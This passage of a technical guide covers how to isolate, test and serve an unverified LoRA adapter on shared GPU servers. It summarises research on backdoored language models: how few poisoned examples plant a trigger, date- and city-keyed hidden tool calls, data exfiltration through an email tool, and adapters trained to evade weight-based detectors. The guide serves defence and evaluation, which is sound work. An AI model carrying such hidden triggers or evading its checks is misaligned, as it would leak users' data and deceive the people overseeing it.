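NVIDIA told the researchers that it does not consider this a security issue, because the leak is coarse and untrusted tenants do not share NVLink, its fast connection between processors. The researchers reply that their attack doesn't need a shared NVLink. NVIDIA has a fair point about spying, since few firms would lose much if another tenant learned the length of their prompts.

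The message channel is a bigger concern for unverified components because it gets around network rules. A hostile component without internet access could pass data to a cooperating program in another partition that has internet access. At 8,500 bits per second, sending the firm's 65 GB base model would take almost two years, but a 40-character password would take a small fraction of a second. The attack relies on a feature of the GH200 and requires the attacker to have a program in both partitions. The simplest defence is to keep partitions with secrets and partitions with unverified code on different processors.

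The strongest option is to give a virtual machine a whole graphics processor. The driver then runs inside the virtual machine, so a driver flaw affects only that machine's workloads. The drawback is that two virtual machines can't share a processor this way, which leaves hardware idle. NVIDIA's vGPU software, sold separately, can divide a processor among virtual machines and give each its own driver, but it doesn't work on Arm-based systems such as the GH200.

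### 56 workloads on one kernel

Suppose the firm also runs small models on machines with eight graphics processors, each split into seven partitions. One machine then runs 8 × 7 = 56 workloads. If they are all containers on the host, they share one kernel and one graphics driver, and an attacker who exploits a flaw in either could reach all 56.

| Arrangement on one machine | A kernel or driver flaw reaches | A hypervisor flaw reaches |
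|---|---|---|
| 56 containers directly on the host | 56 workloads | No hypervisor in use |
| Eight virtual machines, each with one processor in seven partitions | 7 workloads | 56 workloads |
| Eight virtual machines, each with one whole processor for one workload | 1 workload | 8 workloads |

Each of these numbers is a minimum for the blast radius, which is everything an attacker could reach from one compromised component. An attacker who controls the host also gets any credentials it holds for other systems, as the Hugging Face case showed.

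The second arrangement keeps all 56 slots in use and cuts the damage from a kernel or driver flaw by seven-eighths. It uses some memory for eight extra operating systems and runs a few percent slower, which is a very good trade-off for most firms.

Where the firm places unverified workloads matters as much as how it divides the machine. Suppose it has four such machines, with 224 slots, and seven of the workloads are unverified. If the scheduler, the software that assigns work to machines, spreads the seven across all four machines, all 217 verified workloads share a kernel with unverified code. If it puts the seven on one machine, 49 verified workloads share a kernel with them. If it puts them on one processor inside its own virtual machine, no verified workload shares their kernel, and every slot is still used. The 49 verified workloads on that machine still share the hypervisor with them.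 A firm that cannot accept that needs a dedicated machine for unverified workloads.

The contracts adapter needs the full 65 GB base model, which is far too large for a one-seventh partition, so it should run in the evaluation account in a virtual machine with a whole graphics processor. The plug-in needs no graphics processor and can run in a separate small virtual machine, so that a hostile plug-in doesn't share a kernel with the model under test. The two machines need one connection, for the model's requests to the plug-in and the plug-in's replies.

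### Network, credentials, weights and memory

A virtual machine with unrestricted network access and a powerful credential is not well isolated. Four rules apply at every level, and most firms can adopt them sooner than they can change their hardware.

**Machines that run unverified models should have no outbound network access by default.** DNS lookups should be blocked too, because they can carry data out. In the Hugging Face case, the model's code first connected out to the researchers, which this rule would have stopped. The refined version received commands as questions to the model and returned results as answers, so it needed no outgoing connection. Only testers should therefore be able to send requests to an unverified model.

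The rule should cover the machine's own services as well as the internet. Researchers at the security company Lava found more than 2,000 servers that exposed their GPU monitoring data to the internet without a password, according to Help Net Security's *High-severity NVIDIA vulnerability lets unauthenticated attackers crash GPU monitoring* (2026). A flaw in the monitoring software also let anyone who could reach it crash it. A service that strangers can reach from the internet is probably also open to a hostile model on the same machine.

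Confidential computing systems, described below, offer a good pattern for isolating these machines. In the design by Pattern Labs and Anthropic, the protected program can communicate only through one predefined tunnel to the host. An evaluation machine could work similarly, with one route for test questions and one for results.

The firm should block the cloud metadata service from inside every workload so that a model's code can't get credentials from it. Amazon's version has a setting that limits how far its replies travel, and Wiz recommends using it to keep the replies from reaching containers. Test machines need read access to the evaluation store, but the workload doesn't. A helper outside the virtual machine can fetch the files, check their hashes and hand them over before the model starts, so the workload needs no credentials for the store.

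**Read-only weights.** The test workload should get the base model and adapter on a disk that it cannot change. Otherwise a hostile adapter that takes over the engine could alter the base weights, and every later test on that copy would give misleading results. Saving results to a writable folder shared with the host is also risky. Security NEXT's *隔離実行環境「Docker Sandboxes」に複数脆弱性* (2026) reports that in September 2026 Docker fixed two flaws in its isolated environment for AI agents, one with a severity score of 9.4, that let a hostile guest reach host files outside a shared folder. It is safer for the host to copy results out after the virtual machine has stopped.

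**Clearing memory between tenants.** When a workload ends, its prompts and outputs may remain in the processor's memory or on a temporary disk. The firm should destroy the virtual machine and its disk after each component and reset the graphics processor before anyone else uses it. Processors keep some state between jobs. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, had to reboot between runs because earlier programs could leave a processor slower for the next one. They don't report that any data leaked this way, but a reset takes little time and means the firm doesn't have to guess whether it could.

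The firm can test most of this by running a script in an otherwise empty test machine. The script can try to reach the metadata service, a public website, the monitoring port and a neighbouring machine, and try to write to the weights. Every attempt should fail, and the firm should run the script again after any change to the network or the host.

### Whom confidential computing protects

Vendors sometimes offer confidential computing as a way to run sensitive AI work on shared machines. It protects a workload from the host, whereas the other measures in this section protect the host and its other users from a workload.

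It uses hardware to keep a virtual machine's memory encrypted, so that the host's administrators, its kernel and its hypervisor cannot read it. On recent NVIDIA processors, the protection extends to the graphics processor and its connections. The hardware also produces an attestation, a signed measurement of the software that started inside. A typical sequence has four steps:

1. The model's owner encrypts the weights and keeps the key in a separate key service.
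2. The protected virtual machine starts, and the hardware signs a measurement of its software.
3. The key service compares the measurement with the approved value and releases the key only if they match.
4. The virtual machine decrypts the weights and answers requests, and the host sees only encrypted data.

Confidential computing helps a company that wants to run its private model on someone else's servers, or a hospital that doesn't want its cloud provider to see patient records, but it does not make an unverified model safe. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* states that confidential computing does not protect against a malicious software image from the model's provider, vulnerable serving code, applications that log users' data, side channels such as timing leaks, or physical attacks. Red Hat's poisoned adapter would work just as well in a protected virtual machine, because it sends data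 out through an email tool it has permission to use.

An attestation may not identify the model. In the design by Pattern Labs and Anthropic, the measured program is a general loader that can run many different models and receives the weights after it starts. A valid measurement shows users which loader is running, but they can tell which weights it loaded only if the loader checks a hash. Even then, the attestation doesn't show how the model behaves.

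The performance cost has fallen, but it depends heavily on the setup:

| Workload | Loss in confidential mode | Measured by |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 inference on ordinary Intel processors | 5.51% to 10.68% | Chrapek and colleagues |
| Inference on NVIDIA H100 | 4% to 8% of throughput | Chrapek and colleagues |
| Inference on NVIDIA B200, well configured | About 1% to 3% | Asad and Grunseid |
| Inference on NVIDIA B200, unfavourable configurations | 30% to 40% | Asad and Grunseid |
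| Training on eight B200 processors | 10% to 13% | Asad and Grunseid |
| One H100 that keeps switching models | About 31% to 41% of throughput | Martínez Ibarra and colleagues |

Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, which has an interest in reporting small losses, but they compared the same machine with the protection on and off and published the configurations that performed badly as well as those that performed well. Most of the loss comes from encrypting traffic between processors, so it grows when a program sends many small instructions or moves a lot of data. Loading a model means moving all its weights, which explains the last row. Martínez Ibarra, Stephen and colleagues (2025) found in *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs* that throughput was 45% to 70% higher without the protection when one processor had to keep swapping models.

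An evaluation machine does that, since it loads one component after another. Confidential mode also turns off some of the processor's timing and profiling tools and hides the virtual machine's memory from the host, which makes a suspicious model harder to monitor. The firm should leave it off in the evaluation zone.

Production is different if the firm rents its processors. If another customer's hostile workload broke out and took over the host, the attacker could read the memory of every ordinary virtual machine there. The attacker could switch off a confidential virtual machine but could not read its memory. The contracts team's documents include other companies' prices, so this protection may well justify running a few percent slower.

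## Testing how unverified weights behave

On the isolated test machine, testers can run the base model with and without the contracts adapter on the same invented contracts and score the answers to see whether the adapter improves them. Detecting behavior that the publisher didn't describe is much harder, because a backdoor stays inactive until its trigger appears.

### How a backdoor gets into the weights

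Training adjusts a model's weights until its answers match the training examples. If some examples pair a particular phrase with a wrong answer, the model learns that pairing along with the real task. The trained weights are still an ordinary file of numbers, so neither a file scan nor a signature check reveals the backdoor, as with Red Hat's adapter.

Lelle (2026), in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, measured how few poisoned training examples it takes to plant a backdoor in an adapter. Lelle trained adapters that turn a small model, Qwen 2.5 1.5B, into a filter that labels prompts as harmless or as attempts to hijack an AI system. The training set had 546 ordinary examples. Lelle added hijacking attempts that began with a reference to a particular RFC (a numbered document in the series that defines internet standards) and labelled them harmless. Ten of these poisoned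 examples had no effect. With 15, the filter passed about 31% of attacks that contained the reference, and with 25 it passed all of them. Its accuracy on ordinary prompts was 95.7% both with no poisoned examples and with 25.

Larger models may be easier to poison. On Qwen 2.5 7B, which has 7 billion parameters (learned numbers), 15 examples were enough to reach a 96% success rate.

A trigger can be a detail of the context, not only a phrase. *SilentCall* (2026) describes an agent (a model that uses tools) trained to make one extra, hidden tool call when the date in its instructions was in 2026. The triggers in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) include the user's city, a range of network addresses, the language of the request and a formal tone. Testers tend to keep such details constant, so they may ask thousands of varied questions with the same date or city and never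 set off the backdoor.

### Comparing the adapter with its base model

The simplest test sends the same prompts to the base model with and without the adapter. Answers about supply contracts should differ, because the adapter is meant to change them. Answers about other subjects should differ much less, so a tester can sort these by how much they differ and read the ones that differ most.

The testers should compare the model's actions, as well as its answers, with those of the base model. They can give the model a stand-in mailbox and document search that only record requests, and look for calls that the base model does not make. They should also repeat part of the test with a later date, with different cities and user names, in every language the firm uses, and in both casual and formal wording. Most of these changes affect a single field in the prompt, so they are easy to make.

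A difference does not prove sabotage. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall et al., 2026), the final report of a US intelligence research programme on backdoors, describes weaknesses that models develop on their own by learning a wrong shortcut, such as always associating cows with grass. Attackers can exploit these too. The firm can reject an adapter without determining whether a fault is deliberate.

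### Searching for the trigger

Lelle also built a detector that tries out likely triggers. It puts each of about 20 short phrases in front of known attacks and records how often the adapter passes the attacks as harmless. It then calculates the average pass rate and the gap between the highest pass rate and that average. Both numbers are close to zero for a clean adapter. Lelle set the thresholds just high enough to flag none of four clean adapters and counted how many poisoned ones exceeded them.

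| Adapters | Phrases tried | Poisoned adapters flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B, RFC trigger | Other RFC references, but not the trigger | 30 of 30 |
| Qwen 1.5B, RFC trigger | No RFC references | 25 or 26 of 30, depending on the measure |
| Llama 3.2 1B, RFC trigger | Other RFC references, but not the trigger | 3 of 3 |
| Qwen 1.5B, trigger claiming an administrator's approval | Nothing like the trigger | 2 of 3 by the average; the gap did not work |

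The detector can find a trigger that is not on its list because a backdoor often reacts to similar phrases. After training with 50 poisoned examples, a Qwen adapter reacted to 96% of attacks that began with a different RFC reference, but only 17% of those that cited another standards body, even when the wording had the same structure.

Testers cannot predict which phrases will be similar enough to a trigger to activate its backdoor. Llama 3.2 1B, trained on the same poisoned examples, learned the trigger's first word, "per", instead of the RFC reference. It even reacted to a nonsense phrase that began with "perfunctory". The trigger about an administrator's approval was a longer string of common words, and its backdoor reacted to almost nothing except close variants, so a tester with a sensible-looking list of phrases could miss it.

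Lelle's filter also had an easy property to test, because each prompt had one right label. The contracts adapter writes free text, so the testers must first decide what counts as a failure. An unexpected tool call would be a good first one to include.

Poisoned models tend to memorise their poisoned training examples. The scanner in Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) therefore prompts a model to reproduce fragments of its training data and looks for suspicious strings in them, so it does not need a list of phrases to test. It ranks the strings by how strongly they draw the model's attention away from the rest of the prompt and how much they narrow the range of possible replies.

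According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, the scanner detected 36 of 41 models with fixed-reply backdoors and flagged none of 13 clean ones. The largest model tested had 14 billion parameters, and the firm's base model is about eight times that size. Microsoft reports that the scanner works best when the trigger always produces the same reply. A backdoor that makes a model write insecure code in many different ways is harder to find.

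A search can also come close to the trigger without setting off the backdoor. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) applies a search method to a public test model whose trigger is the word "DEPLOYMENT" between two vertical bars. The method ranked phrases such as "you are now deployed" first, but none of them produced the hidden reply. Testers should follow up a cluster of odd, related candidates even if the model answers all of them normally.

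### Inspecting the adapter's weights

Testers can also look for signs of poisoning in the adapter's weights, without having to guess triggers. In *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026) calculated 20 statistics for each adapter and trained a simple classifier on 400 clean and 100 poisoned adapters per base model. On each of three base models with two to three billion parameters, the classifier correctly classified all 100 test adapters, 50 clean and 50 poisoned. However, the test used the same two triggers as the training set, and the researchers assumed that the attacker would not try to evade the detector.

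Lelle had similar success on Qwen 1.5B, where a single statistic separated all 30 poisoned adapters from the four clean ones. On Qwen 7B, however, the random starting point of each training run changed the statistic more than the poisoning did. With no false alarms allowed, the best of 19 statistics caught only 9 of 19 poisoned adapters. Thresholds also depended on the adapter's rank, which sets how many parameters it has. A threshold set at rank 16 missed every poisoned adapter at rank 8 and flagged every clean one at rank 32.

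Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues got some of their strongest signals from how far an adapter concentrates its changes in a few directions, but Lelle found that most measures of this kind performed close to chance. A firm should therefore not expect a published detector to work on a different base model. To check an adapter for gpt-oss-120b, it would probably have to train its own collection of clean and poisoned adapters, which is a lot of work for one request.

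Some methods try to identify a backdoor's trigger from the model's weights. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, compares a modified model with its trusted base and with about five clean modifications of the same base. For all 14 ordinary backdoors on two small models, the method's top-ranked word piece out of roughly 50,000 was part of the real trigger. The method fails against an attacker who knows about it. When Khilar trained eight backdoored models to keep the measured signal low, the method found none of their triggers, although the backdoors worked as well as before.

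Khilar also summarises cryptographic proofs that, for certain kinds of network, someone who constructs the weights directly can hide a backdoor from every efficient test. The proofs do not cover backdoors installed by training on poisoned examples, and there is an argument that these must be discoverable in principle. The firm cannot rely on that argument because it does not know how the adapter's publisher made the weights.

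The US programme's experience fits these results. Reese and colleagues report that weight analysis is quick and works best on small models with a reference set, but is much weaker on large ones. Searching for triggers was arguably the most successful approach, but it needed much more computation.

### Probing internal activity

A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity while it processes a prompt. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* cites probes that ranked prompts that would activate a backdoor above ordinary ones more than 99% of the time. Some were trained on generic examples that did not contain the trigger.

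*LLM Forensics* (2026) reports nearly perfect separation of triggered and ordinary prompts in models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters. It also reports that the internal features that detect a trigger do not necessarily control the behaviour that follows, so switching them off may leave the backdoor working.

A probe has nothing to detect if no test prompt contains the trigger. It may therefore be more useful in production, where an attacker has to supply the trigger to use the backdoor. The firm would need a serving engine that gives the probe access to the model's internal activity, and a rule for what happens when the probe raises an alarm.

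### What a clean result proves

If the testers send 3,000 independent prompts to the adapter and find no failures, they can be 95% confident that its failure rate on such prompts is below about 0.1%. An adapter that fails on a fraction *p* of such prompts has a (1 − *p*)^3000 chance of giving 3,000 clean answers, and this chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.1%. The 95% bound is roughly three divided by the number of prompts, so a bound of 0.01% would take 30,000 prompts.

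A failure rate just under 0.1% still allows almost ten failures a day if the 30 teams send 10,000 requests a day. The bound also assumes that the prompts are independent. If the testers write 100 questions and reword each one 30 times, they have 3,000 prompts but perhaps only about 100 independent tests, and the bound is closer to 3%.

The calculation also covers only prompts like those in the test. Suppose the trigger is the name of a supplier that appears in one of every 10,000 contracts. If the testers draw 3,000 contracts at random, there is a 74% chance that none mentions the supplier. If the trigger is next year's date and every test uses today's, the tests will miss it no matter how many prompts they include. A low average failure rate also means little when an attacker can choose when the trigger appears.

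Small samples also leave the detectors' false-alarm rates uncertain. Microsoft's scanner flagged none of 13 clean models, which is consistent with a false-alarm rate of up to about 21%. Lelle's test on four clean adapters is consistent with a rate of up to 53%, and the tests by Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues, on 50 for each base model, with a rate of up to about 6%. Before using one of these tools, a firm should run it on several dozen adapters that it trained itself.

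### Repairing a suspect adapter

Huo, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *LoRA-Patch*, tried to repair poisoned adapters without knowing the trigger. Their method assumes that the base model is clean and uses it as a reference:

1. Run harmful and harmless requests through the base model and calculate the average difference in internal activity between the two groups. This difference gives a direction associated with refusing a request.
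2. Do the same with the adapter attached. In their tests, backdoored adapters moved this direction further from the base model's than a clean adapter did.
3. While the model is answering, add a correction in its last eight layers that pushes the activity back towards the base model's direction.

The correction leaves the weights unchanged, so the firm has to load it every time it uses the adapter. Building the correction took about 15 seconds on one model. The researchers tested adapters for school mathematics with five kinds of backdoor, each of which made the model comply with harmful requests. The table gives the averages.

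| Base model | Trigger works, before | Trigger works, after | Mathematics accuracy, before | Mathematics accuracy, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 76.8% | 39.0% | 72.3% | 70.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 73.7% | 40.2% | 70.6% | 69.2% |
| Mistral 7B | 78.2% | 50.1% | 59.7% | 57.4% |

The repair worked better than the alternatives the researchers tested. On Llama 3 8B, further training on clean data left the trigger working 78.4% of the time, and removing parts of the network left it at 80.2%. But a backdoor that still works about 40% of the time after the repair is a serious problem. The repair was also weaker on a second task, where the trigger's success rate on Mistral 7B fell only from 78.6% to 71.1%. When the researchers trained adapters to resist the repair, the average relative reduction in the trigger's success rate fell from about 56% to 22%.

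The method restores a model's tendency to refuse harmful requests. Huo and colleagues did not test backdoors like the one in Red Hat's adapter, which leaked data in response to ordinary requests. They also did not consider a backdoor in the base model.

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* cites another repair method, a specialised form of training that improved removal without knowledge of the trigger. But Reese and colleagues call complete removal an unsolved problem and warn that defenders cannot be certain a treated model is clean.

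### Retraining, and why clean data may not help

Instead of repairing the stranger's adapter, the firm can discard it and train its own on the base model. This removes the unknown publisher, but the training data could also introduce a backdoor. Teams sometimes assume that they can dilute a few bad examples with plenty of good ones.

Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, found that diluting training data can bring out a hidden behaviour. They instructed the model Qwen3-8B to answer in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers, containing no German, for a user named Michael. A fresh copy of the model trained only on these lists never answered in German. They then added 100,000 similar lists that the ordinary model had written for other users. The resulting model answered in German to 72% of the prompts that mentioned Michael and to none of the others.

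The extra training time does not explain the result, because training on the 5,000 lists alone for the same number of steps had no effect. The researchers suggest that the contrast between poisoned and clean lists matters. The name always appears with the task in the poisoned lists, so training on them does little to link the hidden trait to the name. Adding clean lists, which contain the task without the name or the trait, makes the name the feature that predicts the trait.

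They found a smaller effect with harmful behaviour. They trained Qwen3-8B on examples of cheating on tasks, paired with an instruction to cheat. When the trained model received that instruction, another model judged 6.7% of its answers to be misaligned (at odds with its developers' intentions), compared with 4.3% before training. When clean examples made up 80% of the training set, the rate was 15.7% with that instruction but 4.5% with an ordinary one, so a routine test would have missed the change.

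These experiments used small language models and poisoned data that the researchers made themselves. The clean data also had to resemble the poisoned data, because the German effect disappeared when general instructions replaced the clean number lists. But a firm's own contracts might well resemble a vendor's contract examples. The firm should test the adapter it trains on the final mixture, because the vendor's data could look harmless when tested alone. Clarke and colleagues also suggest removing features that identify a data source, such as its templates or tags, but they have not tested this.

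### Accepting uncertainty and limiting access

If no test can rule out a backdoor, the firm can limit what a backdoor could do. This seems the best default because it works against triggers nobody has thought of. For example, the hidden tool call in *SilentCall* does no harm if the model has no tool that can send data out.

Restricting access is enough when a person reads the model's output before acting on it and mistakes are easy to correct, but not when an important decision depends on the output. Lelle's filter can do damage without any tools, because a one-word answer lets an attack through. An adapter could also misreport the liability clause in one supplier's contracts, and a lawyer who trusts the summary might not notice.

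Retraining is worth the cost when a model has to act without review, for example by sending messages or approving payments, or when many teams will depend on it for years. It is also the better choice if the firm already has suitable data it trusts. Repair makes sense mainly as a temporary measure, combined with restricted access, for an adapter the firm cannot yet replace. If the tests find a working trigger, the firm should reject the adapter, because whoever planted one backdoor may have planted others.

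Restricted access is reasonable for the contracts adapter. It can summarise contracts, without mailbox or web access, for lawyers who check the originals. The plug-in can have read access to the contracts folder only. Someone should regularly compare a sample of the adapter's summaries with the base model's. If the contracts team later wants automatic replies to suppliers, the firm should train its own adapter first.

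A test result applies to one combination of weights, instructions and tools. The firm should repeat the tests in these cases:

- **The files change.** This includes a new adapter version, a new chat template, and any compression or merging.
- **The base model changes.** Lelle's results for Qwen and Llama show that the same poisoned data can produce a different trigger on a different base model.
- **Someone trains the model further.** Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, found that even entirely harmless training examples can weaken a model's safety behaviour.
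- **The model gets a new tool, permission, language or group of users.** Each could introduce a trigger that the earlier tests did not include, or give an existing backdoor more to reach.
- **Researchers publish a new kind of trigger or a better detector.** The firm should keep the tested files so that it can run the new test on exactly the same weights.

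## Sharing one model server among adapters, plug-ins and users

The contracts adapter has passed the firm's tests, with limits on what it may do. The platform team now has to decide whether to load it into the engine that serves the other 29 teams. The decision depends on how an engine combines an adapter with a base model, and on where in the surrounding software one team's adapter, data or plug-in can affect another's.

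### How one base model serves many adapters

Most of a language model's weights are in matrices, which are large tables of numbers. The model turns each token into a list of numbers and multiplies that list by one matrix after another. LoRA leaves each original matrix, *W*, unchanged and learns a correction for it. The correction is the product of two much thinner matrices, *B* and *A*, so the adapted matrix is

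*W′* = *W* + *BA*

Suppose *W* is a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, which holds about 16.8 million numbers. At rank 16, *B* is 4,096 × 16 and *A* is 16 × 4,096, so each holds 65,536 numbers and the adapter stores 131,072 for this matrix, about 0.8% as many as *W*. The product *BA* is as large as *W*, but these few numbers can describe it because it can change the model's calculations in only 16 independent directions.

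The full formula also multiplies *BA* by a scaling factor, *α*/*r*, where *r* is the rank and *α* is a setting (Li, Ma and Yan, 2026, *Bilateral Protection for Private LoRA Inference with Intel TDX*). Software normally reads *α* from the adapter's configuration file, so someone who edits only that file can strengthen, weaken or cancel the adapter. This is one more reason for the promotion record to cover every file.

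A server never has to build *W′*. For a list of numbers *x*, the result *W′x* equals *Wx* + *B*(*Ax*). The engine can calculate the *Wx* part for a whole batch, a group of requests that it processes together, and then add each request's own correction:

| Request in the batch | Calculation with the shared matrix | Correction added |
|---|---|---|
| Contracts team, contracts adapter | *Wx₁* | *B₁*(*A₁x₁*) |
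| Personnel team, its own adapter | *Wx₂* | *B₂*(*A₂x₂*) |
| Sales team, no adapter | *Wx₃* | None |

Each correction takes about 131,000 multiplications, compared with 16.8 million for the shared part. Li, Ma and Yan describe two research systems from 2024 that made this sharing efficient. Punica runs the corrections for different adapters together on one processor, and S-LoRA manages the memory that adapters of different ranks need.

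### What an adapter can do to other teams

The engine adds an adapter's correction only to requests that name the adapter. The contracts adapter cannot read the sales team's prompt or change its answer, whatever the publisher trained into it, because the engine does not use the adapter's weights to compute that answer. A backdoor would harm the contracts team and anyone else who chose the adapter. The harm could spread further if the model had tools, as when Red Hat's adapter sent data out through an email tool.

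One team's high-rank adapter can still take memory that the engine could have used for other teams' requests, because one vLLM setting fixes the highest rank for the whole server. vLLM's adapter guide advises against setting it much higher than the largest adapter needs. At rank 256, the two thin matrices in the example above would hold 2.1 million numbers, or 12.5% as many as the original matrix. The firm could set a limit of 64 and refuse any adapter with a higher rank.

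Keeping teams separate also depends on the engine applying the right adapter to each request, leaving *W* unchanged, and never reusing one adapter's results for another. Several common features of serving software can break one of these conditions.

### Adapter names and loading rights

A request selects its adapter by name, in the field that normally holds the model's name. vLLM lets an administrator replace an adapter's weights while keeping the name, which suits researchers who retrain an adapter continually. In production, a team's requests can therefore start using different weights without the team changing anything.

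vLLM can also find adapters on demand through add-ons called resolvers. When a request contains an unknown name, a resolver looks for a matching adapter in a local folder, in cloud storage or on Hugging Face, as vLLM's *LoRA Resolver Plugins* describes. If the firm has set up several resolvers, the engine uses the first match. Two adapters with the same name in different places would then make the result depend on the search order. Resolvers also give loading rights to anyone who can send a request, because the request itself triggers the load. vLLM's developers describe downloading from the hub this way as insecure and not meant for production.

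The firm can avoid most naming problems by putting part of the manifest's hash in the name, as in "contracts-3fa9", and never reusing a name. Each new version then gets a new name, so users have to switch to it deliberately.

Resolvers work only if runtime loading is on, and vLLM's developers advise against that in production unless the environment is isolated and fully trusted. Other software may need it, though. For example, AIBrix's *Lora Dynamic Loading*, a guide to managing adapters on Kubernetes, lists runtime loading as required. The platform team should therefore check the settings of the running engine as well as the configuration it wrote.

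vLLM's API key is a weak way to control who loads adapters. According to vLLM's security guide, the key does protect the loading function, but it is the same key that lets a team ask questions. If all 30 teams have it, any of them can load or remove an adapter once runtime loading is on. Some functions don't check the key at all, including one that pauses the engine and one that updates the model's weights. In addition, NVD's *CVE-2026-48746*, an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, describes a flaw that let callers use the API without the key in versions from 0.3.0 until 0.22.0.

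Putting a gateway in front of the engine is safer. The gateway is a separate program that forwards only the requests the firm allows, and the engine should accept connections only from it. The gateway can also check which team may use which adapter. Otherwise, anyone with the key can list every adapter's name and file location and send requests to any of them, which is a problem if one adapter was trained on private contracts.

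Each time it loads an adapter, the team should send a few known questions and compare the answers with those from the evaluation zone, because vLLM can load an adapter incorrectly without reporting an error. gpt-oss-120b is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many sub-networks, called experts. Adapters for such models come in two layouts. If the operator serves both from one engine and declares the wrong layout for an adapter, vLLM loads its weights into the wrong places and the answers are garbage.

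### Merging an adapter into the base model

An engine can also add *BA* to *W* once and keep the result, which saves the extra calculation on every request. Some users do this routinely. In the threat model Lelle uses, the person who downloads the adapter merges it with the base model and deploys the combination.

Merging an adapter into the base weights on a shared server removes the separation between teams, because every request that uses the merged matrices gets the adapter's behaviour, including any backdoor, whether or not the request names the adapter. Deleting the adapter file doesn't undo the merge. Subtracting *BA* comes close but leaves small rounding errors, so the clean way to undo the merge is to reload the original weights.

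dLoRA, another 2024 system that Li, Ma and Yan describe, decides while running when to merge an adapter and when to separate it again. Automatic merging may be fine among adapters that one team trained, but the firm should turn it off on any engine that serves a third-party adapter. If the contracts team needs a merged model for speed, the platform team should merge into a separate copy of the weights and send the result through evaluation as a new component.

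### Prompt caches that leave out the adapter

A model must process the whole prompt before it can answer, so engines store the intermediate results and reuse them when another request begins with the same text. These results can occupy tens of gigabytes in a long session, according to Noor, Rafee and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs in Cloud*. They depend on the adapter as well as the text, because the adapter changes the matrices that produce them.

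vLLM handles this correctly inside one engine. vLLM's *Automatic Prefix Caching* explains that it divides a prompt into blocks and gives each block a key. The key is a hash of the block's tokens, the previous block's key, and extra values that include the adapter's ID. Two teams that send the same text to different adapters get different keys, so neither receives the other's results.

Larger installations often add a second cache that several engines share, so that one can reuse another's results. Song, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Preserving Provenance in Shared KV Caches for LLM Serving*, read the source code of three connectors that link vLLM to such a cache: LMCache, Mooncake and vLLM's own file store. All three store results under a key based on the text and the base model's name, without the adapter. A second engine with a different adapter therefore retrieves the first engine's results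 as if its own adapter had produced them.

One test measured the damage with two adapters trained to give opposite labels to film reviews. One adapter labelled 94% of 100 short reviews correctly when it worked alone, but 64% when it received the other's stored results. The change turned 32 right answers wrong and 2 wrong answers right. In a similar test, replacing only the first quarter of the stored prompt cut accuracy from 92% to 76%. Neither test involved an attack, and the engine reported no error.

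The problem depends on how the firm distributes requests. Song and colleagues ran four engines, two of them with weights stored at lower precision, behind one shared cache. When they spread requests evenly, about 10% of requests reused results from the other kind of engine. When they kept sending similar requests to the same engine, almost none did. The problem is worst for a newly started engine, which depends on the shared cache because its own is empty. In a simulated update to new weights, a new engine received results from the old version on all 100 requests, and its accuracy was 73% instead of 92%.

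Version 0.5.20 of SGLang, another open-source engine, includes a value derived from the adapter's name and path in its cache key, so adapters with different names don't share cached results. But when Song and colleagues replaced an adapter's weights without changing its name or path, the new adapter received the old one's cached results for the whole 5,376-token prompt. This is another reason to give every version a new name.

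Their fix adds a stable identity for the adapter to the cache key, along with the version and precision of the weights. For SGLang, they compute this identity from the adapter's contents, which takes about a second the first time for a 40 MB adapter. They found no measurable slowdown when an engine reads from the cache. Storage use grows because results that engines wrongly shared before now need separate copies. In one test with four configurations, it rose from 214 MB to 856 MB.

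The researchers wrote the fix themselves, and the LMCache project had already closed an earlier proposal for an adapter-aware key as not planned. Until its software includes a similar fix, the firm can give each adapter its own section of the shared cache or leave the shared cache off. The tests used vLLM 0.9.2, an old version, so the platform team should check whether the key in the connector it runs identifies the adapter.

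Some developers deliberately reuse results across adapters because separate copies take more computation and memory. *ForkKV* (2026) describes how agents with different adapters must each process and store the same long input. *Efficient Multi-Adapter LLM Serving via Cross-Model* (2025) presents a modified vLLM for a special kind of adapter that can safely use the base model's results. *Shared-Prefix KV Reuse Across Standard LoRA Adapters* (2026) examines how much quality ordinary adapters keep when they reuse results without that special design. An operator who sees a setting with a name like "cross-adapter reuse" should find out which kind of reuse it enables before turning it on.

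Shared caches also leak a little information through timing. If a team guesses a text, sends it, and the answer starts unusually fast, someone else has probably sent the same text recently. OSV's *CVE-2025-46570* (2025) rates this flaw in vLLM before version 0.9.0 at 2.6, or low. vLLM now accepts a salt, a secret value added to the cache key so that only requests with the same salt share cached results. The salt is optional, so the gateway should add a long random one for each team.

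The three connectors that Song and colleagues examined also drop the salt. In the researchers' test, an observer with 100 candidate prompts identified the victim's prompt 93% of the time from timing alone. The attack works only if the observer's list contains the right prompt, so it can't reveal an unknown contract, but it could confirm that the firm is working from a particular draft.

Models that accept images need one more precaution because vLLM lets callers label an image with an identifier to avoid hashing it again. If two callers use the same identifier for different images, both get results based on the first image. The gateway can prevent this by removing the identifiers, so that vLLM hashes the images instead.

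### Leaks between requests in the same batch

Requests in a batch occupy separate rows of the same calculation. In a correct engine running an honest model, one row should not affect another, but a programming error can let this happen. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-73558*, vLLM before version 0.27.0 could give one request part or all of another user's result from the same batch, because a number in the processor code overflowed. OSV's *CVE-2026-73558* (2026) rates the flaw 5.3, or medium, because it would be hard to exploit on purpose, though the possible loss of confidentiality is high. Leaks like this between users are the most practical reason to keep a shared engine up to date.

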